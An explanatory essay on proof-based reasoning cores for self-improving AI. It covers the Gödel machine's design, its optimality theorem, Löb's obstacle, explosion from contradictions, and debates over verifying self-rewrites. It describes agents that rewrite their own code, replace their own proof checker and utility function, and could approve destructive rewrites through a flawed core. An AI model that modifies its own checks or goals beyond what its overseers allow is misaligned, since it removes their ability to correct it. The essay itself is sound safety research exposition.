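# Can an AI designer rely on a single proof-based reasoning core that is guaranteed consistent?

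## Why designers wanted a logical core

A proof-based reasoning core is the part of an AI system that derives conclusions by formal proof and uses them to approve the system's actions or changes to its own code. Researchers have proposed such cores since the late 1950s, first for programs that would reason about everyday problems and later for self-improving AI, meaning systems that redesign themselves repeatedly with little human review. Proof appeals to designers because, unlike a test, it covers every case at once. But in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a core that contradicted itself could approve anything. Designers therefore want a core that is guaranteed consistent, though it is not obvious what such a guarantee covers or how much safety it provides.

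### A program that may replace its sorting routine

Suppose a program sorts lists of numbers by bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps those in the wrong order. A standard version makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons on a list of n items, or about 500 billion for a million items. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, needs at most about 19 million. The program may replace its routine with any other, but only after proving that the new one gives the same output with less work. The statement it must prove is called the target theorem, which in this case might be "for every list the two routines return the same output, and for every list of four or more items the new one makes fewer comparisons".

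To state and derive this theorem, the program needs a formal system consisting of a fixed language, a set of axioms and mechanical rules of inference. The axioms would describe numbers, lists and the effect of each instruction in the programming language. One typical rule lets the program write the line B once it has written the lines A and "if A then B". A theorem is any statement that can be derived from the axioms by the rules, and its proof is the list of lines that leads to it.

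The proof searcher looks for a proof by brute force, guesswork or any other means. A separate piece of software, the proof checker, checks whether each line of a purported proof obeys the rules. Designers have to trust only the checker. If the searcher produces a faulty proof, the checker rejects it and the program keeps bubble sort, but a faulty proof that gets past the checker changes the code.

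A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, for example, that the two routines agree on every list and that they differ on some list. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because true statements cannot contradict each other, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

Testing the new routine on every possible input is impractical. Twenty different numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and the program has to handle longer lists than that. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the advantage of formal verification is that it either establishes a property for all inputs or finds a counterexample that helps the engineer fix the system. *Trustworthy AI* lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use formal verification.

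The designer still has to choose the right target theorem. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes formal methods as writing specifications that create proof obligations, designing systems to meet those obligations, and verifying by algorithmic proof search that the systems meet them. These steps don't correct a bad specification. If the target theorem for a sorting routine required only that the output be in ascending order, a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

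### Three requirements that can fail separately

The designer of a core needs axioms that do not contradict each other, axioms that are true of the machine and the world, and code that implements the logic correctly. Strictly, "guaranteed consistent" covers only the first of these.

If the axioms contradict each other, a valid proof of the target theorem exists even for a routine that erases the list, so the checker can work perfectly and still approve that routine.

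False axioms are harder to notice when they don't lead to a contradiction. Many versions of merge sort find the middle of a segment by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. Suppose the axioms treat the machine's integers as ordinary integers, which have no upper limit. The program can then prove the routine correct without contradiction. But if the machine stores positions as signed 32-bit numbers, they cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. In a long enough list, the sum passes that limit and wraps round to a negative number, and the routine fails. The clause about speed has a similar gap, since the program can infer a shorter running time from fewer comparisons only if its axioms about how long each operation takes are right.

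These are errors about a computer, which engineers at least know in detail. An AI system, especially a robot, acts in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identifies this as perhaps the main difference between verifying AI and verifying ordinary software, whose correctness engineers define against a fixed and known machine model. In the framework of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a safety proof therefore holds relative to a world model, an explicit description of how the environment behaves. If that description is wrong, the system may do harm even though the proof is valid.

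The implementation can also introduce errors. A formal system needs a program to check its proofs, and that checker runs on top of a compiler, an operating system and a processor. If one line of the checker applies a rule where it does not hold, the program accepts "theorems" that the formal system never proves. Engineers have made real progress on this problem. *Research Priorities* cites seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the program that controls access to the hardware), whose developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification. Running a core on such a kernel would remove a class of crashes and unsafe operations, but it would not affect whether the axioms are true.

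### What made proof attractive for self-modification

Program code is itself a formal object, written in a precise language, unlike a bridge or a patient, which is hard to describe exactly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that because code is formal and runs in the almost perfectly deterministic environment of a computer chip, designers may be able to give strong guarantees about what an agent is trying to do, including how it rewrites itself, even where nobody can prove how its actions will turn out. The paper was written for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Inspecting Deep Blue's code would not show that it was going to win, but might show that it searched for winning positions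 rather than losing ones.

An agent whose tactic fails can update its model of the world and try again, but an agent that damages its own goals may never try to repair them, since the damaged goals now direct its efforts. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected most goals to be stable in principle, and compared the agent to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. But an agent can protect its goals this way only if it correctly predicts what a change to itself will do, and a self-improving AI might have to make a million code changes in succession without a catastrophe in any of them. According to Fallenstein and Soares in *Vingean Reflection*, the initial agent's reasoning about its future versions therefore has to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

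Proof seemed to offer that level of reliability because machines can check very long proofs. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used chip design as an example. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it leaves the factory, so engineers prove the design valid beforehand. Human engineers guided the search for a proof, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length and the theorem-proving programs of the time could not search them alone. A machine then verified the result, since a person who misjudged only one step in a million would misjudge ten thousand steps in a proof of ten billion. Yudkowsky argued that mechanical checking makes a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as one of ten. He suggested that an AI might combine the human ability to invent large designs with a machine's accuracy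 in verifying each step, and so keep its goals stable as it rewrote itself many times.

Chip verification is good evidence that large systems can satisfy an exact specification. It is weaker evidence that the same can be done for an AI's goals, because nobody has specified goals as precisely as engineers specify an arithmetic unit.

### The arithmetic of many rewrites

The appetite for near-certainty comes from multiplication. Suppose each rewrite carries a 0.01% chance of a fatal error, and suppose the errors are independent. The chance that 10,000 rewrites all succeed is

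0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37,

so the system will more likely than not come to grief along the way. Over a million rewrites the chance of success is about 4 in 10^44. To have a 99% chance of surviving a million, a designer must push the error rate down to about one in 100 million per rewrite. Testing can hardly establish such a rate. A tester would need roughly 300 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident of it, and each rewrite produces new code that needs its own trials.

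A proof for every rewrite seems to take the problem away, but the calculation assumed independent errors, and all these proofs go through one core. Write p for the chance of a separate error in each rewrite, q for the chance that the core itself has a flaw (a false axiom, say, or a bug in the checker), and s for the chance that the system survives all n rewrites in spite of the flaw. Then

P(all n rewrites succeed) = (1 − q)(1 − p)^n + q·s.

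Perfect proof-checking brings p to zero and leaves 1 − q(1 − s). If q is 1% and a flaw is nearly always fatal in the end, the result is about 99%, whether there are ten thousand rewrites or a million. That is far better than 37%, but further proofs in the same core cannot raise it, because approvals from the same checker are not independent. A long run of rewrites also gives a flaw more chances to matter, since the searcher goes through huge numbers of candidate proofs and the flaw can open a shortcut to a target theorem that has no valid proof.

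The whole case for the core therefore depends on how small a designer can make q, and on the evidence that q is that small. The figures above are illustrative, and nobody has measured either rate for a self-improving AI.

### From the Advice Taker to seed AI

The idea that a deduction should trigger an action is nearly as old as AI research. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed a then-unwritten program called the Advice Taker. McCarthy presented the paper at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to an MIT progress report he wrote with Minsky, though a later reprint dates the conference to December 1959. He observed that people program computers mostly with commands but instruct each other mostly with statements of fact. The Advice Taker would accept statements in a formal language, draw their immediate consequences, and improve its behaviour just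 by being told things.

McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The premises are that the speaker is at a desk, that the desk and car are at home, and that the home and airport are in the same county. Further premises are that the speaker can walk within the home and drive within the county, and that the goal is to be at the airport. The program derives a chain of statements from these premises, ending in *do(go(desk, car, walking))*. Once it derives a statement of this form, it acts. McCarthy also wanted the method to extend to self-improvement. He thought a system of human-level intelligence should have an improving mechanism that could itself improve.

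The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticized the example in the discussion that followed. McCarthy had assumed that "at" is transitive, so that someone at a desk that is at home is also at home. Bar-Hillel replied that if "at" means being close to something, the assumption is false, and applying it repeatedly would show that everything is close to everything else. He also doubted that "walk to the car" follows in any serious sense from the premises, since a taxi might be cheaper and the premises omitted the time of the flight. McCarthy answered that by "at" he had meant the relation between a place and a larger place containing it. He said he was illustrating a kind of reasoning, not solving a practical problem, and the program was meant only to derive what to do next, not to prove that the traveller would reach the airport. But he conceded the general point, so the gap between valid reasoning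 and true premises was acknowledged from the first proposal of this kind: "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed".

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) traces the separate history of self-improvement back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one might program a child's mind and educate it. He also cites I. J. Good's argument in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, used rules of thumb to produce new ones, but could not guarantee that the new ones were sound.

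By 2000 the term "seed AI" was in use for a system that starts small and improves itself. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked how such a system could remain benevolent, and ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail as the system improved. The headings of its design chapters include Bayesian reinforcement (learning by updating probabilities), layered mistake detection and "wisdom tournaments", but not formal proof. The emphasis on proof came within a few years. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was designed to rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would be beneficial, and the draft of Yudkowsky's (2006) chapter already included the chip comparison.

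### Whether useful changes can wait for a proof

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, has defended a particularly thorough version of the logical approach, in which the AI is built on a consistent logic so that its makers can verify that certain undesirable statements never become theorems. If the makers find a proof of "the system may not open the valve", and the system is consistent, then "the system may open the valve" is not a theorem, and the system cannot use it to justify opening the valve. The argument depends on consistency because the same proof would not rule out any theorem in an inconsistent system.

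Critics object to the words "the valve", because the machine must translate camera images and sensor readings into symbols, and symbols back into movements, and no exact translation exists in either direction. A translation that is right 99.99% of the time is good engineering, but a proof about the symbols then holds in the world only 99.99% of the time, so the error rate is the same as in the calculation above. This objection is much stronger against proofs about conduct in the world than against proofs about code, such as the one about merge sort.

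Designers can also use proof without making the whole AI a logic system. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They would let even an inscrutable system make recommendations, provided it supplied a machine-checkable safety proof with each one, so the logical core would only have to check proofs.

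*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is sympathetic to the project but concedes that proofs are often hard to produce even for relatively simple programs, and it allows weaker substitutes such as a proven upper bound on the probability of failure. Yampolskiy reports that Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson went further, holding that a system must program itself by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable. Their judgment predates the language models that now write formal proofs. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that such models, together with small trusted checkers, have made self-modification with proof practical, and she gives a working example. Her system can alter the rule by which its own interpreter applies functions, but only with a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. It accepted a change that lets a number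 act as multiplication by that number, so that (2 3 4), previously meaningless, yields 24. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. This is real self-modification under proof, but a change that makes an AI better at research would need a far more ambitious theorem than one showing that old results are preserved.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in program verification, disputed the need for new logical foundations in an exchange with a defender of MIRI's research. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, but a self-improving AI can choose to rewrite itself into a successor that is easy to verify. Steinhardt sketched a method that divides the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and records a transition from one region to another whenever any state in the first could lead to any state in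 the second. The result is a finite diagram that includes everything the program might do and some things it never would, and a computer can check it completely. Some safe successors would fail the check, but Steinhardt thought this tolerable.

Steinhardt's opponent agreed with him about the algorithms but denied that they solved the problem. The designers of the first system cannot examine the millionth one, because much cleverer predecessors will have built it on principles that the designers do not understand. The designers have to argue in general terms that each system builds only successors it has proved safe, and the first system has to be able to reason in the same way about its own successors. A core that tries to do this runs into the Löbian obstacle, a theorem of logic that Steinhardt's diagrams do not address.

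The defender proposed a thought experiment in which Steinhardt's brain is copied into a computer and the copy improves itself through billions of small changes, judging each by careful but ordinary human reasoning. The defender predicted that the copy would end up with different values, stop working, or see the risk and leave most of the changes unmade. The defender thought only formally verified proofs could give it enough confidence to go on. Steinhardt thought there was probably a form of reasoning that is closer to human thought than to formal logic, is not subject to the theorem, and is still safe enough. He also asked for a concrete system in which the obstacle causes harm, since his own work with real programs suggested otherwise. The defender could offer only toy models, saying that nobody knew how to write down a self-rewriting general AI.

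Neither Steinhardt nor the defender established the premise he needed. Steinhardt named no form of informal reasoning with an error rate near one in 100 million, and human reasoning about one's own future conduct is unlikely to be that reliable. The defender showed that ordinary reasoning is probably too unreliable for billions of changes. He did not show that a formal core would be reliable enough, since its axioms about the world would come from the same fallible people.

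## How the Gödel machine uses proof to approve its own changes

The Gödel machine is the best-known attempt to specify a single proof-based reasoning core in full. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a formula expressing its own unprovability. The machine also uses self-reference. Its axioms describe its own program, so it can prove theorems about what that program will do.

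### The parts of the machine

The machine runs in cycles numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to the end of its life at cycle T. Its whole memory at cycle t is a single string of bits, s(t). Some stretches of this string have names: x holds the inputs from the environment, y holds the outputs (such as control signals for a robot), *time* holds the clock, and p holds the software. Rewards arrive as numbers in the input. The machine's goal is to maximize a utility function u, typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present cycle to the last:

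u(s, Env) = E[r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where Env is the state of the environment and r(t) is the reward at cycle t. A designer who cares more about disasters than averages can substitute worst-case reward.

At the start, p consists of two programs that run side by side. The initial problem solver, e(1), interacts with the environment. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm and need not be a good one. The proof searcher produces pairs, each made up of a candidate program, *switchprog*, and a proof about it. Switchprog carries out the rewrite, which may replace one subroutine or the whole of p. A bit called *switchbit* starts at 0. Once the searcher has proved the target theorem for the current switchprog, the machine sets switchbit to 1 and hands control to switchprog.

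A memory diagram in Schmidhuber's *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009) shows which programs can write where. The small programs that generate proofs can read all of memory, but they can write only to a scratch area, to switchprog and, through a few fixed instructions, to the proof. Only switchprog can write to p, and it runs only after a successful check. It cannot overwrite the clock or the inputs. So until the first rewrite, a bad guess by the searcher can do damage only if the fixed instructions accept a bad proof.

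### Six kinds of axiom

The formal system, which Schmidhuber calls A, starts with axioms of six kinds.

| Kind | What the axioms describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How memory changes from one cycle to the next | The 64-bit pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless it overflows or a flag signals a jump |
| Reward | The cost of instructions and outputs, and the value of inputs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever the input in bits 17 and 18 is 11 |
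| Environment | How inputs depend on earlier outputs | The environment follows an unknown probability distribution from a known set |
| Uncertainty and string manipulation | Arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics and operations on bit strings | The standard axioms of probability theory |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at cycle 1, including p | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula for u above |

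The initial-state axioms require p to contain a description of itself. p can do this without circularity because a program can print its own text. Instead of storing a copy of itself, p can include a short routine that reconstructs the initial memory.

The machine might combine its hardware, environment and probability axioms to derive that, if certain bits now have certain values, then at some point in the next 15,597 cycles a particular six-bit input will have a probability above 99.8%. Such theorems let it compare the rewards two programs would earn.

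The environment axioms are the hardest to get right. Schmidhuber's options range from "the environment follows some computable distribution" to "the environment is completely predictable", and he argues that any such assumption can be formalized, since otherwise nobody could write scientific papers about it. But an assumption that can be formalized may still be false. A weak assumption is more likely to be true of the real world, but supports fewer proofs.

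### Six instructions for building a proof

The searcher does not write proofs line by line. It runs *proof techniques*, short programs that print proofs, much as a three-line loop can print a thousand lines of text. Besides ordinary arithmetic, the language of these programs has six special instructions:

- *get-axiom(n)* adds the nth axiom to the current proof.
- *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies the kth rule of inference to the mth and nth theorems in the proof and adds the result. If the rule does not fit, the machine stops the proof technique.
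- *delete-theorem(m)* removes a theorem to free memory, after which no later step can use it.
- *set-switchprog(m, n)* copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog.
- *check()* tests whether the last theorem in the proof is a target theorem and, if it is, starts the handover.
- *state2theorem(m, n)* turns the present contents of bits m to n of memory into a theorem.

Only these instructions can alter the proof. Schmidhuber concludes that an incorrect theorem can never get into it, which makes checking the finished proof trivial. In effect, the instructions are the machine's proof checker, and like any checker, they cannot detect a false axiom.

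### How a memory reading becomes a theorem

Unlike the other instructions, *State2theorem* adds statements without deriving them. The machine needs it because it cannot deduce its sensor inputs and has to read them. The machine also needs it because, when a program has already run for seven million cycles, looking up the result is much faster than deriving each cycle from the initial state.

Suppose a proof technique calls *state2theorem(6, 9)* at cycle 7,770,000. The instruction checks that it can safely read bits 6 to 9, reads them along with the clock, and adds a theorem such as "at cycle 7,775,555, bits 6 to 9 were 1001". The check and the reading took the 5,555 cycles in between. Because the theorem includes the time, it remains true when the bits later change.

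The bits could change while the instruction is reading them. For example, a four-bit counter might move from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) during the reading. If the instruction reads the first two bits before the change and the last two after it, it gets 0100, or 4, which the counter did not hold at either moment. The hardware axioms might well imply that the counter stood at 7 or 8, and the system would then contradict itself.

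Schmidhuber recognised that reading part of the machine's state can change it. The instruction pointer, for example, changes many times while it is being read. He suggested that the hardware could copy fast-changing values into a reserved area at regular intervals, but this does not help if the bits to be read include the reading routine's own temporary variables. *State2theorem* therefore begins with a fixed test of whether reading the bits could change them, and does nothing if it could. The machine can sometimes deduce such values by analysing its code, but it cannot determine all of them. Schmidhuber compares this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

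An ordinary formal system has fixed axioms, but this one gains a premise each time *state2theorem* reads the machine's state. Proving the original axioms consistent is therefore not enough, because they must also be consistent with everything the machine will ever read. They will be if they are true and the hardware works. But if a stray particle flips a bit, *state2theorem* can accurately report a memory state that the hardware axioms rule out, and a single such contradiction would make every target theorem provable.

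### The target theorem

The sorting program described earlier had to prove only that a new routine gave the same output with fewer comparisons. The Gödel machine has to prove a statement about the rest of its life:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The symbol ⊕ means "with this one bit set as shown". The inequality means that expected total reward from cycle t₁ onwards is higher if the machine hands control to switchprog than if it continues running p. Switchprog is part of memory on both sides, but it runs only on the left.

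The cycle t₁ lies slightly in the future, because matching the theorem to the machine's actual state and making the switch both take time. A proof that switching is beneficial at cycle 1,000,000 may not hold at cycle 1,000,001, so *Check()* first calculates whether it can still set switchbit to 1 before t₁. If it cannot, it abandons the switch. Otherwise it sets the bit, waits until the clock has passed t₁, and starts switchprog.

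Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem with "≥" in place of ">". The machine then changes itself as soon as it proves that the change will not make things worse.

The machine does not have to calculate either side to prove that the left side is larger. Such a proof may be possible, for example, if switchprog doubles the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher and takes negligible time to install. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8.00 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, and work out the details later. Limited rewrites like this one are often easier to justify than total ones.

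Proof has an advantage over testing for an agent that lives only once. A full test of one way of behaving would take the agent's entire life, but with a proof it can compare two futures without living through either. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm relied on measurement. It let a program modify itself, tracked its rewards, and undid changes that had not been followed by faster gains. It worked in practice on a complex task, but it could reject a harmful change only after trying it.

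### The global optimality theorem

A machine that accepts the first improvement it finds might miss a much better one. Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 is meant to rule this out. Under the theorem, if the machine changes itself because it has proved the target theorem, running the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later. This holds for any utility function that a designer can formalize, "assuming consistency of the underlying formal system".

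Let V₁ be the utility of switching now and V₀ the utility of carrying on. Suppose the machine has 1,000 cycles left and earns 1 unit of reward per cycle. The searcher has found a program that would earn 2 units per cycle but would never rewrite itself again, so V₁ = 2,000. If nothing better were in prospect, V₀ would be 1,000 and the machine should switch. But suppose the searcher, left alone, would after another 100 cycles find and install a program that earns 3. Then

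V₀ = 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800,

and the target theorem is false, even though the candidate earns twice as much as the present program. If the better program were 600 cycles away, V₀ would be 600 × 1 + 400 × 3 = 1,800, and the machine would do best to switch at once.

This is also how the proof of Theorem 4.1 works. If switchbit stays at 0, p keeps running, and p includes the searcher. V₀ therefore already includes the value of every alternative the searcher would later find and install, with the delay before each one. The machine can weigh switching now against all future search by comparing V₁ with V₀, and if V₁ really is greater, waiting cannot be the better choice.

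Schmidhuber uses the words "assuming consistency" to justify the step from "A proves that V₁ > V₀" to "V₁ > V₀". He argues that if switchprog were not the best choice, a consistent system could not prove that it was. That follows if A can also prove V₁ ≤ V₀, because A would then contradict itself. But V₁ ≤ V₀ may be true without being provable in A. Suppose an environment axiom implies that running a robot's motor at double speed doubles its reward, but doing so actually burns the motor out. If no other axiom or reading conflicts with this one, the system is consistent. It proves the target theorem, the machine doubles the speed, and the rewards stop. The step requires a system that is sound, at least about target theorems. Schmidhuber may have meant soundness by "consistency", but his assumption as written is too weak for his conclusion.

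"Globally optimal" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because a rewrite is compared only with what this particular searcher would find in the time available, not with the best program that exists. If the searcher is too slow ever to find anything better, V₀ is low and a mediocre rewrite passes. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the result is relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy.

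People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents a good first rewrite from leading to a destructive second one. He answered that V₁ covers everything that happens after the switch, including all later rewrites, so the first proof has to take them into account. The same rule protects the machine's goal. The machine may replace its utility function only if it first proves that the replacement is good by the standards of the present one, so it cannot adopt a bogus function that gives huge rewards for nothing.

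The first proof therefore has to cover the behaviour of a program that may have a different proof checker, and Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove about a successor that uses the same logic. Researchers still build on the Gödel machine result. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates its theorem in strict and relaxed forms and claims that the guarantee carries over to an "introspective self-improvement program". That guarantee would still depend on the axioms being true.

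### How the searcher divides its time

The searcher cannot predict which proof technique will succeed or how long it will take, so Schmidhuber adapts Leonid Levin's universal search method. Each proof technique w is a program with an initial probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. If the language has K instructions and w is l instructions long, P(w) might be K^(−l). In phase i of the search, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^(−i) and gives each one 2^i × P(w) steps. It erases each technique's temporary results before starting the next.

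Suppose there are only four techniques, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

| Phase | A (1/2) | B (1/4) | C (1/8) | D (1/8) | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 128 |
| 8 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 32 | 256 |

If only C can prove the target theorem, and it needs 20 steps, it fails in phase 7, where it gets 16, and succeeds in phase 8. The search takes 464 steps in all, compared with 20 for running C alone. It uses 252 steps in the first seven phases, then 192 on A and B and 20 on C in the eighth.

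The search takes at most a fixed multiple of the time the successful technique needs, and the multiple is proportional to 1/P(w). Schmidhuber's Theorem 5.1 expresses this in O() notation, which describes how running time grows with the difficulty of the problem and ignores constant factors. The search is optimal by that standard because 1/P(w) does not depend on the difficulty. But the constant can be enormous. If a language has ten instructions, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of 10^(−20), and a searcher that performs a billion steps a second could work for more than 3,000 years before running that technique's first step.

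Schmidhuber expects the machine to reduce such constants by rewriting its searcher. If a rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher can spend half its time on techniques that begin with the last successful one. But the machine has to find its first target theorem on the original search schedule. He leaves open which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them. Each added theorem shortens the search, but the designer has to make sure it is correct.

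### Hutter's fixed proof searchers

The closest relatives of the Gödel machine are two designs by Marcus Hutter. One of them, HSEARCH, solves well-defined problems, such as factoring a number. It goes through all proofs in order of length, looking for programs that provably solve every instance of the problem within a stated time. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running whichever program has the best proven time bound for the current instance. Its running time is that of the fastest program that provably solves the problem, multiplied by a factor just above 1, plus a constant that does not depend on the instance but may be enormous.

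Before AIXI(t,l) acts, it examines every proof of up to L bits and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. Each program can be at most l bits long and use at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, AIXI(t,l) runs all of these programs, of which there may be 2^l, and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate of its own reward. The setup takes on the order of L × 2^L steps. Even for 100-bit proofs, about the length of a 12-letter word in ordinary computer text, that is roughly 10^32 steps.

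Neither design can alter its proof searcher, so neither can remove this overhead. The Gödel machine can alter its own proof searcher if it finds a proof that the change is worthwhile. It could start with AIXI(t,l) as its initial problem solver. Suppose the environment gives a reward each time the machine presses a lever. AIXI(t,l) would receive no reward during its very long setup phase, but with suitable axioms the Gödel machine could find a short proof that it should interrupt the setup and start pressing.

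Schmidhuber counts the fixed searcher in Hutter's designs as a weakness, and for speed it is one. But it helps a designer who wants a core to rely on, because the software that judges proofs never changes and people can inspect it once. The Gödel machine may replace that software, and the only safeguard is a proof that the old software accepted.

### Improvements the machine has to ignore

Gödel showed that any formal system that includes arithmetic either is inconsistent or leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that even a Gödel machine with unlimited time and memory must therefore ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs are too long for it to find. For some environments and utility functions, no target theorem is provable, so the machine never replaces its initial problem solver.

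Most people don't insist on proof that a change will help before they adopt it. Doctors adopt drugs and programmers adopt software based on trials, and Schmidhuber's own success-story algorithm kept changes that had merely been followed by better results. A strict Gödel machine would have to pass up all such improvements unless it could turn the evidence into a proof about expected reward. Schmidhuber does not think this limit should worry anyone, because people are in no better position when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, but that is true only of people who insist on proof.

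For safety, staying unchanged is the right response when the machine finds no proof. But missing improvements hurts performance, and the loss could be severe if useful rewrites rarely have short proofs. Schmidhuber says that usually nobody knows in advance whether a given problem solver can be provably improved.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, worked with him on an implementation. By 2011 they had built a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) that could run a first Gödel machine written in self-referential code. They then wrote a chapter, "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", for *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (edited by Wang and Goertzel, 2012). In their introduction, the editors describe the chapter as presenting a formal model that is theoretically optimal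 under certain assumptions.

Muehlhauser's 2013 interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* describes how far the work had got. Steunebrink had built a system called Sleight, which translated programs written in Scheme and ran them on a virtual machine that they could inspect and modify as they ran. A program could examine its own variables and call stack, the record of which routines are waiting for others to finish. Sleight divided its work into such small blocks that a program on an ordinary desktop computer had about 50 million opportunities a second to pause and inspect itself. A program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine.

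Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved, but constructing the Gödel machine was still "ongoing work". He was trying to encode the rules by which Sleight executes programs inside a program that Sleight was running. These rules correspond to the hardware axioms in Schmidhuber's design. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they normally assume that the data do not change during the reasoning, and here the data would include the prover's own changing state. The implementation could therefore modify itself, but it did not yet have the proofs that were supposed to control the modifications. Steunebrink was not optimistic that anyone could program a Gödel machine, run it and simply wait, so he was also pursuing a second project on systems that grow under supervision, with tests and corrections along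 the way.

No complete Gödel machine appears to exist. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the required proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems whose results come from noisy observations, so they replace each proof with a statistical certificate. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists self-improving coding systems alongside Schmidhuber's design, and the results reported for those systems are benchmark scores. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, drops the proof requirement. Amin's self-modifying interpreter requires a proof before each change, but the proof does not cover the total reward the system will earn over the rest of its life.

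## What one contradiction does, and how contradictions get in

The Gödel machine runs any rewrite whose target theorem it has proved. This policy protects it only if the target theorems for bad rewrites have no proofs. In an inconsistent system with classical logic, every statement is provable, so even the target theorem for a rewrite that erases the machine's software would be provable.

### From a contradiction to any statement in four lines

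Suppose a system has proved some statement P and also its negation. Let Q be any other statement, on any subject. Four lines are enough to derive it:

1. P (a theorem)
2. Not P (also a theorem)
3. P or Q (from line 1, by addition)
4. Q (from lines 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism)

Addition (also called disjunction introduction) lets us infer "A or B" from "A", whatever B is, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. Disjunctive syllogism lets us infer B from "A or B" and "not A". For example, if the keys are in the kitchen or the car, and they are not in the kitchen, they are in the car. Neither rule can turn true premises into a false conclusion. But lines 1 and 2 cannot both be true, so the derivation starts from at least one falsehood, and Q may be false too.

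Logicians call this explosion. A logic can prevent it only by dropping addition, disjunctive syllogism or some other step that ordinary proofs rely on, as paraconsistent logics do. Some versions of classical logic allow an even shorter proof, because their axioms include every statement of the form "if P, then if not P, then Q". A Gödel machine with such axioms could derive Q from a contradiction with one call of *get-axiom* and two of *apply-rule*.

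### Which rewrite the machine would carry out

Let Q be the target theorem for a switchprog that overwrites the machine's software with zeros. Q states that expected reward will be higher if the machine hands control to this program. Once the proof contains both P and not-P, Q follows, and every instruction works as Schmidhuber designed it. *Apply-rule* adds only lines that the rules permit, and *check()* finds a target theorem at the end of the proof. The machine then sets switchbit to 1 and runs the switchprog, which erases its software. The optimality theorem does not cover this case because it assumes consistency. Q's negation is also provable, but that would not stop the machine, because *check()* tests only for target theorems.

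Every possible rewrite now passes, so the order of the search determines which one the machine carries out. Schmidhuber's searcher gives more time to shorter proof techniques. A technique that exploits the contradiction has to derive P and not-P, write some program into switchprog, and then derive the target theorem for that program. Deriving the contradiction takes the same number of instructions whatever the program is, and the final steps vary little, so these techniques differ in length mostly by how many instructions they need to write the program.

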